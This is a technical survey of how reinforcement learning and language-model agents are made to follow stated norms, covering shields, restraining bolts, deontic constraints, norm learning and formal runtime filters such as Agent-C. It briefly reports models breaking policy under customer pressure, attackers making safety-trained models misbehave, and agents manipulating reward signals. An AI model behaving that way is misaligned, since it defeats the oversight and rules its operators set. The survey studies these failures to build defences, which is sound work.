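minimise r₁ + … + r_N

subject to w·V^π*(s) ≥ w·V^π(s) + ε for every other policy π on the hull and every state s, and rᵢ > 0 for every norm

Here w is the list of weights (r₁, …, r_N, 1), V^π(s) is the list of a policy's values for all the objectives, and ε is a small positive number. The first line minimizes the penalties, and the constraints require the target policy to have a higher weighted value than every rival. If every episode starts in the same state, only the constraints for that state are needed. Q-learning then runs with the resulting penalties, as with an ordinary normative bolt.

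### The market before sunset

Neufeld and colleagues tested the ordered bolt on a conflict between two of the merchant's norms. The more important one requires the merchant to get from home to the market before sunset, and the other forbids entering dangerous areas. The only way to the market leads through one dangerous area. A second lies further along, on a route with more resources. The linear program returned a penalty of 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. After 10,000 training episodes, the merchant crossed the first area, avoided the second and reached the market in time.

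The more important norm has the smaller penalty because, as with the pacifist merchant, each penalty reflects what the agent would gain by breaking that norm. A simplified version of the sunset case, with illustrative rewards and no discounting, shows this. Let w₁ be the penalty for missing the deadline and w₂ the penalty for each visit to a dangerous area.

| Plan | Reward | Deadline missed | Visits to danger | Total |
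|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | yes | 0 | −w₁ |
| Reach the market through one dangerous area | 100 | no | 1 | 100 − w₂ |
| Reach the market through both | 210 | no | 2 | 210 − 2w₂ |

The ranking puts the second plan first because it meets the deadline with as little danger as possible. The second plan beats the third only if w₂ exceeds 110, the extra profit from the second dangerous area. With w₂ = 110, the second plan's total is −10, so without a deadline penalty the merchant would stay at home. Any w₁ above 10 is enough to change this, because most of the incentive to reach the market already comes from the 100 the merchant earns there.

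Now suppose the designer ranks the danger norm first instead. The target is then to stay at home. The smallest penalties are close to zero for the deadline and just over 105 for danger, down from 110 even though the danger norm is now more important.

Choosing penalties by importance can therefore go wrong. With a penalty of 200 for missing the deadline and 50 for danger, the totals are −200, 50 and 110, so the merchant would go through both dangerous areas and arrive on time.

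Neufeld and colleagues also ran the merchant with the danger norm alone, and it circled near its home until time ran out. This is the correct result under a strict ranking, because any trip to the market would add a violation and no profit can justify one. A designer who wants the merchant to trade has to add a norm that requires it and rank that norm above the ban on danger. Under a strict ranking, anything important enough to excuse a violation has to be stated as a norm.

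### Switching norms on and off

The agent can keep a separate Q-table for each norm, which makes it possible to suspend a norm after training. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the learned value for norm i, and let fᵢ(t) be 1 while the norm is in force and 0 otherwise. At step t, the agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + Σᵢ rᵢ fᵢ(t) Qᵢ(s, a)

In the test, the merchant was forbidden to cut wood, with a computed penalty of 88.1. From step 15, it was permitted to cut wood if it wasn't carrying any, which the bolt represented as a reward of 88.1 that cancelled the penalty. The merchant passed the first tree without cutting, took wood from the second once the permission was in force, and cut no more after that.

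This restores some of the normative supervisor's flexibility, which agents trained on violations had lost. Neufeld and colleagues note that a change may require recomputing the penalties, but that the program can reuse the convex hull.

Switching a norm off is quick, but the resulting policy may not be the best one for the new set of norms. If the Q-tables describe what happens when the agent takes one action and then follows the policy it has learned, their values depend on the agent continuing to obey the old norms. Suppose a valuable rock lies behind two dangerous areas, and the merchant has learned to turn back between them. After the designer lifts the ban, the first step's value in the profit table may still be based on the merchant turning back, so the merchant may never reach the rock.

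### Keeping the norm as a formula

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas don't turn the norm into a number at all. They use a deontic logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism, in which

⊗[α cstit: φ]

means that agent α ought to see to it that φ. The content φ can include a probability. For example, P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal) requires the agent to reach the goal without first entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 0.85.

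In this logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever is true when it acts optimally. Acting optimally means maximising some measure of value, so each obligation presupposes an unstated reward in addition to the task reward. Makarova and Abbas observe that the problem therefore has two levels, because the agent must find the policy that maximises the task reward among those that maximise the unstated reward. This has the same form as ranking norms above the reward. However, Makarova and Abbas check the formula directly and never construct the unstated reward.

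Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula and improves it one state at a time. Let λ be the required probability, and x(s) the probability of satisfying the formula from state s under the current policy. For each action a, the algorithm computes

Y(s, a) = Σ Pr(s, a, s′) x(s′), summed over the next states s′

It keeps the actions with Y(s, a) ≥ λ and switches to the one with the highest Q-value if this raises the expected reward. It stops when no state changes.

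The resulting policy is only a local optimum, so changing it in two states together might improve it even though no change in a single state does. The algorithm found the best policy in a four-state example, but on a six-state grid with a hazard it stopped at a worse one for both formulas that Makarova and Abbas tried. They then let it pick a permitted action at random some of the time. For the formula about avoiding the hazard, it then found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs at the most successful setting.

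The algorithm as published also has a gap, because it checks each state separately. Suppose a trip must succeed with probability at least 0.9 and has two legs. The first leg succeeds with probability 0.95, and the agent can't change that. On the second leg, driving slowly always succeeds and driving fast succeeds with probability 0.92. The algorithm allows driving fast, since 0.92 is above 0.9. The whole trip then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.92 ≈ 0.87, below the required 0.9. Makarova and Abbas's proof assumes that the check rules this out.

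Unlike a strict ranking, the threshold lets the designer choose how much risk to accept, as a probabilistic shield does.

### Fewest violations or none

Minimising violations is different from never committing one, a distinction the philosopher Robert Nozick drew in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose a mob will kill several people unless the authorities punish an innocent man. If their goal is to minimise violations of rights, they should punish him, since one violation would prevent several. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. He argued that rights are "side constraints", which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including minimising violations of rights.

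Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, the ethical embedding and the ordered bolt all minimise violations. They rank norms strictly above the reward, which resembles a side constraint in that the agent can't break a norm to gain reward. It can still break one to avoid further violations, as the merchant did when it entered one dangerous area because the way around it led through two more. An ordered bolt would have the same effect. Unlike Nozick's authorities, who would prevent other people's violations, the merchant prevents its own. But some of the norms in these experiments also cover what others do. The vacuum robot's norm against injuries counts every injury, even if someone else left the glass on the floor.

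These methods also minimise an expected, discounted total, which can differ from a plain count of violations. With a discount of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count for 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96, slightly less than one violation now, so an agent may put off a violation even if this means committing two later. Taking the expected value also hides how violations are distributed across episodes. A policy that breaks a norm once in every episode has the same average as one that breaks it ten times in every tenth episode, and *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* points out that no average of this kind can distinguish such policies.

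Blocking comes closer to a side constraint. A filter that removes the actions forbidden in the current state never allows a violation now to prevent more violations later, as long as some permitted action remains. Makarova and Abbas's method also imposes a constraint, but on the probability of an outcome over the whole run, so an agent may risk a violation as long as the total risk stays within the limit.

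A ranking can imitate such a filter if it uses a discount factor of zero for violations, so that only the present action counts. Nozick anticipated this kind of construction in a footnote. He considered a goal that gives infinite negative weight to "my" violating someone's rights, and dismissed it as a gimmicky way of presenting a constraint as a goal.

The imitation also has the filter's weakness. The car at the junction would turn into the one-way lane, whereas an agent that minimises violations over the whole trip would take the bypass. Minimising is better here on either view, since the car avoids the violation without committing another. The two views differ only when the agent has to commit a violation to prevent others. Minimising then seems reasonable for a norm against entering dangerous areas, but much less so for a norm against killing.

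Arnold and colleagues' phrase "maximally satisfy the norms" suggests minimising norm violations. This approach still gives an answer when every option may break a norm, as in their drought example.

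## The case for learning norms from people

Every method described so far starts from norms that somebody has written down. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that anyone can write enough of them for a machine that acts on its own in many areas of life. They wrote that even a literal translation of the whole body of law was far beyond what engineers could do, and that it would work badly because lawmakers write for people who interpret the text case by case and already share its background values. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point in 1958 with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Writing the rule in logic only moves the problem to the labelling function, since somebody still has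 to decide whether "vehicle" is true of a bicycle.

Engineers can prove that a system meets a formal requirement, but not that the requirement is the right one, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

Russell and colleagues also distrust hand-written rewards, because a very capable agent might manipulate its own reward signal. They suggest that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) "may offer a viable approach", but only as one of several research directions. For the near term, they expect ethicists and engineers to design simplified rules for machines such as self-driving cars. So they disagree with Arnold and colleagues mainly about more general machines.

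### Inferring values from behaviour

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, including one that gives zero for everything, so IRL needs a way to choose between them. A common version, maximum entropy IRL, assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better course of action. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) is

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ))

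A trajectory worth 2 points more than another is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The program picks the reward function that makes the observed trajectories most probable.

Behaviour can reveal things that a rule leaves out. Records of driving near schools show how much time drivers give up for safety, whereas the rule □(near school → slow) doesn't specify what speed is slow enough. The method also tolerates occasional mistakes by the people observed. *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) explains that in a later version, cooperative IRL, the person acts as a teacher.

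In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) object that a rule-based agent can't reason about conditions its designer didn't encode, and can't act sensibly when it is unsure what is right. They treat the correct ethical utility function as a hidden part of the environment, which makes the problem a partially observable MDP. The agent assigns a probability to each candidate function and updates these probabilities as it learns more. Information therefore has value because it leads to better decisions later.

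They illustrate this with a deliberately absurd problem called Cake or Death. The agent believes it equally likely that the right act is to bake someone a cake, worth 1, or to kill three people, worth 3. The wrong act is worth 0, and the agent can ask a companion which is right without penalty.

| Policy | Value if baking is right | Value if killing is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
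| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent sensibly asks, but if nobody is there to answer, it kills three people, because 1.5 is greater than 0.5. A penalty of more than 2 for wrongful killing would prevent this, but the designer would have to include it in the candidate functions, because the agent can only learn which of those candidates is correct.

In a more realistic example, a robot has to fetch an object from a burning room without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. The short route leads through the fire, which destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route avoids the fire but carries a 5 percent risk of losing the object. Asking the owner costs 0.5. Without discounting, Abel and colleagues' figures are:

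| Policy | Owner prefers the robot | Owner prefers the object |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Ask, then take the better route | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask. On these figures, that is true only if the robot puts the probability that the owner prefers the object between 0.625 and about 0.97. At even odds, asking is worth 5.6 and the long route 5.7. The 6.5 is also calculated as if the object is saved even when the robot burns, whereas the −11 is not. The example still provides a way to calculate when a question is worth asking, which a fixed list of norms lacks.

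Teachers may also disagree. Abel and colleagues leave open how to handle this, but mention that one person could teach the agent and take responsibility for it, or the agent could maximise some combination of everyone's preferences. In slides from a talk, Conitzer (2017) notes that learning from people will at best match current human moral decision-making, although pooling many judgements could cancel out individual errors.

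### Habits instead of rules

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that written rules are brittle when a situation is ambiguous or norms change, and that following them doesn't build lasting habits. A shielded agent, for example, may still propose unsafe actions after training. They also argue that a single reward hides the trade-offs between different moral concerns and encourages the agent to exploit whatever the designer happened to measure.

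They draw instead on virtue ethics, which judges character rather than single acts. On this view, a designer should give the agent stable dispositions, such as honesty, and test whether they last when the incentives or the agent's partners change. One technique they discuss, affinity-based reinforcement learning, maximises

E[R] − λL

where R is the reward and L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a "virtue prior", a policy that displays the desired trait. In an experiment modelled on the game *Papers, Please*, the agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ increased.

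This formula has the same weakness as a fixed penalty for violations, because a large enough reward outweighs any given λ. A ban does better when incentives change, since in the trinket shop it works whatever the chance of being caught. Virtues would have the advantage where no rule fits, but Ghasemi and Crowley report no experiments of their own. Their proposed design also starts with a "Deontic Guard", a hard filter for non-negotiable constraints, and only then chooses between a virtue-based policy and one that maximises good outcomes.

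### Training language models on written principles

Developers of language models combine learning from people with written norms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward model's score. If answer A scores 2 points more than B, people should prefer it about 88 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

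Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from a model. Developers write principles in ordinary English, such as preferring the less harmful answer. A language model uses these principles to criticise and revise its answers and to judge which of two answers is better.

Such a principle is explicit, but unlike a logical constraint it has no exact truth conditions, so the model has to interpret words like "harmful". The model can therefore handle cases nobody listed, such as the bicycle in the park, but its interpretation may be wrong. In training, the principles and the demand for helpful answers all affect the same scores, so they can trade off against each other as in a weighted sum. Training makes violations less likely without ruling them out, and developers can't remove a principle from the trained model by deleting a line.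 *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) points out that safety training gives no guarantee after release, since attackers can still make the models misbehave.

### Formal rules for language-model agents

Since 2025, several groups have put formal filters around language-model agents. *LEANGUARD* checks tool calls against a policy written in Lean. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested another filter, Agent-C, on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Under one of Agent-C's rules, the agent may look up an order only after it has confirmed the customer's identity, and only if the order belongs to that customer. A solver checks each proposed tool call against this rule and the record of earlier calls. If the call would break the rule, the language model has to generate another.

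The comparison agents had the same policy in their instructions, in plain English, but no filter. The ordinary requests came from 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. In 17 further tasks for each business, a customer tried to get the agent to break the policy. The results for two leading models of 2025 were:

| Model and business | No violation, ordinary requests, no filter | No violation, malicious requests, no filter | Ordinary tasks completed within the policy, no filter | Ordinary tasks completed within the policy, with Agent-C |
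|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 47.1% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 78.4% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, neither model broke a rule in any task, because the design lets through only calls that satisfy the formal rules. The more informative result is how often the models broke a policy they had been given, especially under pressure from a customer. The formal language matters too. AgentSpec, another rule-based filter, kept a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, within the policy in only 84 percent of the ordinary shop tasks. Kamath and colleagues note that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the data behind the tools, such as who owns an order.

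Other systems show similar gains. In a simulation described in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a shield cut violations from 77 percent to zero, and 80.5 percent of the runs in which it refused an action still ended in a compliant result. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) adds obligations attached to permissions. For example, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must then notify the head of information security. Rego and Cedar, two widely used policy languages, cannot express obligations.

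A filter of this kind can also use learning to supply its labels. In Alamdari and colleagues' system, a language model identifies which events have occurred, and a program checks their order against an LTL formula. They split the work this way because language models are poor at tracking rules such as "if a valid invoice arrives, pay it eventually", particularly when the events are far apart. With this split, even small models detected violations as well as or better than leading models that judged the whole record themselves. In the park example, a learned model would classify a bicycle as a vehicle or not, and the program would apply the formula to that label.

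Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, used temporal formulas for training as well as filtering. Their compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

They tested it on artificial tasks in which an agent must call arithmetic tools in a prescribed order. As a filter, the program blocked a call that broke a rule and issued a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. This raised the average scores of five of the seven models, in one case from 0.596 to 0.867, and slightly lowered those of the other two. With a stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, three models scored lower than they did with no filter.

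The score made up half of the training reward, and the rest came from correct answers and similarity to a reference solution. A small language model's compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 on two kinds of task it had not trained on, and its share of correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 percent. The model had therefore learned something general about following procedures, but it still broke many rules.

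### Learning norms in explicit form

A middle position is to learn from behaviour but store the result as norms that people can read. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, assume that the norms are known and infer their weights. They use the violation costs from their planner, which charges a weight for every step at which the agent suspends a norm. For any set of weights, the program predicts that a demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability

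π(a | s) ∝ exp(−β Σᵢ wᵢ Violᵢ(s, a))

where Violᵢ(s, a) is the expected violation cost for norm i after that action, and β controls how strongly the demonstrator favours low costs. The program adjusts the weights until these predictions match the observed behaviour as closely as possible.

The test used a three-by-three grid with a good cell in the upper-left corner and a bad cell directly below it. Moves succeeded 80 percent of the time. One norm required the demonstrator to be in the good cell at every step, and the other required it to stay out of the bad cell. The learner also had to consider two false candidates, which required the opposite. The learner saw ten runs of ten steps for each pair of weights.

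| True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Demonstrator's behaviour | Inferred weights (good cell, bad cell) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.668, 0.332 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | Goes through the centre | 0.324, 0.673 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | Goes along the right-hand side | 0.082, 0.898 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | Gives up on the good cell | 0, 0.934 |

The learner can't recover the exact weights, because any ratio between about 1.82 and 9.5 produces the route through the centre. In the first three cases, it still reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the last case, it gave the remaining weight of 0.066 to a false norm, "stay out of the good cell". The demonstrator wanted to be in that cell but considered the risk too great. Kasenberg and Scheutz attribute the error to their choice of β. They also note that the running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, which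 makes the method impractical for real systems.

Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, learn the rules from expert drivers. Their system alternates between a deep Q-learner, which looks for the most rewarding way to drive through a simulated town, and inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that fit a set of examples. When the Q-learner favours an action that the experts never took in that state, the system treats the action as an example of something forbidden. Inductive logic programming generalises from the example to a rule, and the system penalises every action that the rule covers. The system learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction at a red light.

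Because the rules act through penalties, they can have exceptions. Deane and Ray put a pothole in the road and added expert drives that went around it. The system learned a new rule about the pothole and gave it a larger penalty than the old rule about staying on the road, so the car left the road briefly and then returned. With a hard ban on leaving the road, the car would have been stuck. However, the system gives newer rules larger penalties because they are newer, even though a recent rule about parking may matter less than an old one about pedestrians. Deane and Ray don't report how many violations occurred during learning.

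### Obligations from a supermarket

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler rule. If demonstrators always take the same action in a state, the learner treats it as obligatory. If they take several actions, the learner treats each as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

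They tested this in a simulated supermarket with twelve norms, including bans on shoplifting, bumping into people and blocking the exit. In one task, the agent had to find the shopping baskets. The 1,000 demonstrations produced an obligatory action for 278 (80 percent) of the 349 positions where the agent had a decision to make, so it had to learn only what to do in the rest. It reached the baskets almost every time from the start of training, whereas ordinary Q-learning needed about 1,500 episodes to become reliable. An IRL program recovered a suitable reward for the same task, but took about 50 hours.

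Ordinary Q-learning on a full shopping trip could produce more than 50 violations in an early episode. The constrained learner avoids violations even during training, because it only repeats what norm-abiding demonstrators have done and every action has a predictable result. But the demonstrators were also Q-learning agents. For the basket task, they learned to follow the norms from a penalty of 50 per violation, so somebody had to program the norms first. The trial and error therefore happened during the demonstrators' training, and the experiment didn't test whether the method works with human shoppers.

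The same program also searches for more general obligations by comparing what changes at places that all the demonstrators visit. From two shopping trips, it inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay and be at the exit. None of the twelve norms requires a basket or a purchase. A customer who walks out with nothing complies with the norm against shoplifting, which forbids leaving with unpaid food, but breaks three of the four learned obligations.

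### The unusual and the wrong

Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one, and a "forbidden" one merely inefficient. More demonstrations would help if every demonstrator obeyed every norm, but people don't. Suppose that in a certain state, people take an unusual but permitted action on one visit in 100, and break a norm on another one in 100. The chance that the learner misclassifies each action then depends on how many visits it sees:

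| Visits observed | Chance of forbidding the permitted action | Chance of permitting the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

More data corrects one error but makes the other almost certain. Ignoring rare actions doesn't help either, because the two are equally rare. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) assumes that most human behaviour is ethical and steers an agent towards it. Even if that assumption is true, how common an action is doesn't determine whether it is right. People rarely run through a supermarket, but it is right to do so to help someone who has collapsed, and theft is wrong even in a shop where most people steal.

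The three methods for learning explicit norms treat missing evidence differently.

| Method | How it treats an action nobody demonstrated |
|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | Permitted in states the demonstrator never visited; not permitted in states it did visit |
| Deane and Ray | Becomes an example of a forbidden action only if the learner finds it the most rewarding |
| Scheutz and Little | Forbidden unless there is instruction or evidence to the contrary |

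Deane and Ray's approach makes the best use of the evidence. A norm is a likely explanation if shoppers never steal even though they would gain from it, but no norm is needed to explain why they never walk in circles, since they would gain nothing by it. The inference works only if the learner and the demonstrators have the same goals. Otherwise, a learner that wants milk would watch people who don't drink it and conclude that milk is forbidden.

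People can correct the remaining errors through instruction, which is easier when the norms are explicit. Anyone who reads the supermarket list can see that paying for the goods is a duty while taking a basket is a convenience, and can delete the rule about the basket.

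## What the guarantees cover and what they assume

Most methods for enforcing stated norms come with a mathematical proof of compliance, but the proofs apply to different policies. A shield's proof covers anything the agent does while the shield is on. The proofs for restraining bolts cover only an optimal policy, which a learning agent may take a long time to find.

### "Never violates"

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a run that starts in the winning region never breaks the shield's formula, whatever actions the learner proposes, including random ones at the start of training. The proof applies whether the learner uses a Q-table or a neural network, because the shield checks only the actions the learner proposes.

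The proof assumes that the model allows for everything the environment can do. In the water tank model, at most 1 litre flows out each second, so the shield lets the controller close the inlet valve when the tank holds 4 litres. If a leak raises the outflow to 2 litres a second, the tank empties in two seconds, while the rule about wear still requires the valve to stay closed.

The proof is also about the formula, which may not match the norms it is meant to express. In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues gave an algorithm for translating norms into a formula. It uses a theorem prover to check, for every combination of labels, whether a state with those labels violates a norm, and writes a formula that keeps the agent out of the states that do. They prove that the formula is true of exactly the histories that comply with the norms, provided the norms mention only the labels or terms defined from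 them. With 20 labels, the algorithm must check about a million combinations.

This result doesn't extend to norms about actions, because the labels describe states. Under O(stop | red light), the algorithm treats every state with a red light as a violation, even if the agent is about to stop. Under a ban on drinking while driving, no state counts as a violation. A second version of the algorithm infers actions from changes of state, so it confused cutting wood with walking to a cell where wood was lying.

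### What the bolt's equivalence means

A restraining bolt enlarges the original problem by adding automaton states. The two problems are equivalent in that an optimal policy for the enlarged problem is also optimal for the original. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that every policy has the same value in both problems, so the equivalence holds for imperfect policies too.

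However, this result is about reward. On the three-by-three grid with a penalty of 3, the best policy enters the forbidden corner and earns 6.3. That policy is optimal in both versions of the problem, so the equivalence holds even though the agent breaks the norm every time.

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* builds the automaton resets into the enlarged MDP and proves its theorems about that MDP directly, so it doesn't rely on the equivalence. The theorems are therefore about how often an automaton reaches its final state, which usually, but not always, equals the number of violations. For instance, the headlights automaton can record a whole night without lights as a single violation.

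### The theorems for ordered bolts

The same paper defines a maximally compliant policy as one that, from every state, minimises the discounted count of violations for each norm. Such a policy exists if every state has an action that is best for every norm.

The merchant with a sunset deadline and a ban on dangerous areas doesn't meet this condition. At home, the deadline norm favours setting out for the market and the danger norm favours staying. An ordered bolt avoids the problem by ranking the norms. A prioritised compliance policy then always exists, because the best policies for the top norm are those that always choose from a certain set of actions in each state. Deleting all other actions leaves a smaller MDP, which has its own best policies for the next norm, and so on down the list.

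The last theorem is that, with the computed penalties, every policy that is optimal for the weighted sum is a prioritised compliance policy, so it doesn't matter which optimal policy Q-learning finds. If the program used only the constraints for the starting state, the theorem covers only episodes that begin in that state.

The theorem assumes that the program's model has the true transition probabilities and rewards. A small error can matter because the penalties are the smallest that work. On the grid, the threshold is 5.14, so a designer might set the penalty at 5.2. If the reward in the upper-right corner is really 5.5 instead of 6, the agent earns 0.9³ × 5.5 ≈ 4.01 by obeying and 0.9 × (10 − 5.2) = 4.32 by entering the forbidden corner, so it learns to break the norm.

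*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* also assumes a known model. Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that their algorithm maintains the required probability of compliance and reaches a local optimum of the reward, but the proof has the gap described earlier, because risks can add up across states. If the algorithm made some choices at random, it would eventually visit the best policy, but they concede that this is little more than trying every policy.

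### Discounted violations

Because the theorems for ordered bolts minimise a discounted count, the policy they describe may commit several later violations to avoid one now. With a discount of 0.9, two violations at step 10 count 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70, against 1 for an immediate one, and the effect grows quickly with the delay:

| Delay of the later violations | Weight of each | Largest number that still counts less than one violation now |
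|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.349 | 2 |
| 20 steps | 0.122 | 8 |
| 50 steps | 0.00515 | 194 |

A discount closer to 1 reduces the distortion. At a discount of 0.99, two violations count less than one immediate violation only if they are at least 69 steps away. In a task that always ends, a discount of 1 would make the agent minimise the expected number of violations. But the same discount applies to the agent's ordinary reward, and the designer may have chosen it to suit the main task.

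Discounting is reasonable for profits, which are worth more if they come sooner, but it is harder to justify for a norm against injuring people, since an injury in 50 steps is as bad as one now.

### Before the agent has finished learning

A theorem about optimal policies puts no limit on violations during training. To converge, Q-learning has to keep trying forbidden actions too. If an agent chooses randomly on 10 percent of its moves and passes once per episode through a state where one of four actions is forbidden, its random choices alone produce about 250 violations over 10,000 training episodes. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but an agent that has to learn on real roads needs a shield or another filter from the start.

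The agent may also stop learning before it reaches the optimum, which is more dangerous when the penalty is only just large enough to make obeying the best policy. With a penalty of 5.2 on the original grid, obeying earns 4.37 and entering the forbidden corner earns 4.32, so a policy that breaks the norm in every episode is only about 1 percent worse than the best one.

With a penalty of 100, walking straight into the corner earns −81, so a policy that otherwise obeys and comes within 0.1 of the optimum can do this in at most about one episode in 850. A larger penalty protects against imperfect learning, but it can also keep the agent at home when every trip carries a small risk.

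### What no finite sample can settle

A learning algorithm is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if it returns a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of samples. The user chooses the permitted error ε and probability of failure δ. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

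PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards, and so for the weighted sum that an agent with a bolt maximises, but not for most temporal formulas. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies it. "The light is on now and at the next step" meets this condition, but "Never enter the private road" doesn't, because a run that has complied for a million steps may still break it.

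Their example has a starting state and two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p, and the other leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The agent doesn't know which action is which, and until it has left the starting state at least once, it can only guess. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

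samples. For δ = 0.05, the minimum is:

| Probability p of leaving the start | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million |

Any fixed number of samples is too small for some value of p. A simulator that lets the learner test any state doesn't help, since the rare event is just as rare in the simulator. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on this example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. All of them needed far more samples as p fell, and a user who didn't know p could not tell when to stop.

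Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas, the kind that shields enforce. Their example amounts to a choice between two rooms where the agent could stay forever. One room is perfectly safe. The other has a small chance at each step, say 1 in 10,000, of an accident that breaks the norm. An agent that stays there will eventually break the norm with probability 1. But if it tests that room for 1,000 steps, it has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no accident, and then it can't tell the rooms apart.

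Choosing the wrong room hardly matters to an agent that discounts violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, the accident adds only 0.001 to the expected discounted count of violations. Discounting gives almost no weight to the distant future, which makes discounted violations learnable but also a poor measure of compliance, because small risks add up over time.

The impossibility result doesn't affect shields, because the designer supplies the model. It also doesn't apply if every episode ends by a known deadline, because the whole formula is settled by then. The merchant's episodes time out, so an algorithm could learn the merchant's norms with a PAC guarantee. A robot that works indefinitely in an unfamiliar building has no such deadline, so the result still applies to it.

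### Extra assumptions and weaker promises

One reply is to assume that the designer knows something about the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use the "recurrence time" T. This is the number of steps after which a run has, with probability at least 1 − ε, settled into a group of states it will never leave and visited each of them twice. T must be large enough for every policy that depends only on the current state. Given T, the number of samples their algorithm needs grows only polynomially with T and the usual quantities.

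The algorithm builds a model as it goes, treating any action it has not tried often enough as certain to satisfy the formula. It computes the best policy in this optimistic model, follows it for T steps and updates its estimates. It stops when the policy can no longer reach an insufficiently tested action within T steps.

This optimism makes the agent explore, but the agent does so by assuming that an untested action complies with the norm and trying it repeatedly to find out. The guarantee covers the policy the agent returns at the end and does not limit the violations it commits while learning.

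If the designer doesn't know T but does know the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min, then T is at most

2|S| log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

where |S| is the number of states. For nine states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 54 billion steps. The true recurrence time is usually much shorter, but a designer who knows only p_min can't rely on that. Perez and colleagues also describe an earlier algorithm by Fu and Topcu that needs to know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. A designer who has built a shield already has roughly this information.

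Yang and colleagues mention a best-effort guarantee as an option, where the algorithm returns a policy and a bound on its error. The bound is correct but may be 1, in which case the policy could be as bad as possible.

Another approach replaces the discounted sum with the average reward per step over an infinite run, so that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Alur and colleagues prove that discounted rewards can't capture even simple "always" and "eventually" formulas in every environment, but average rewards can. They left open whether average rewards could capture all of LTL.

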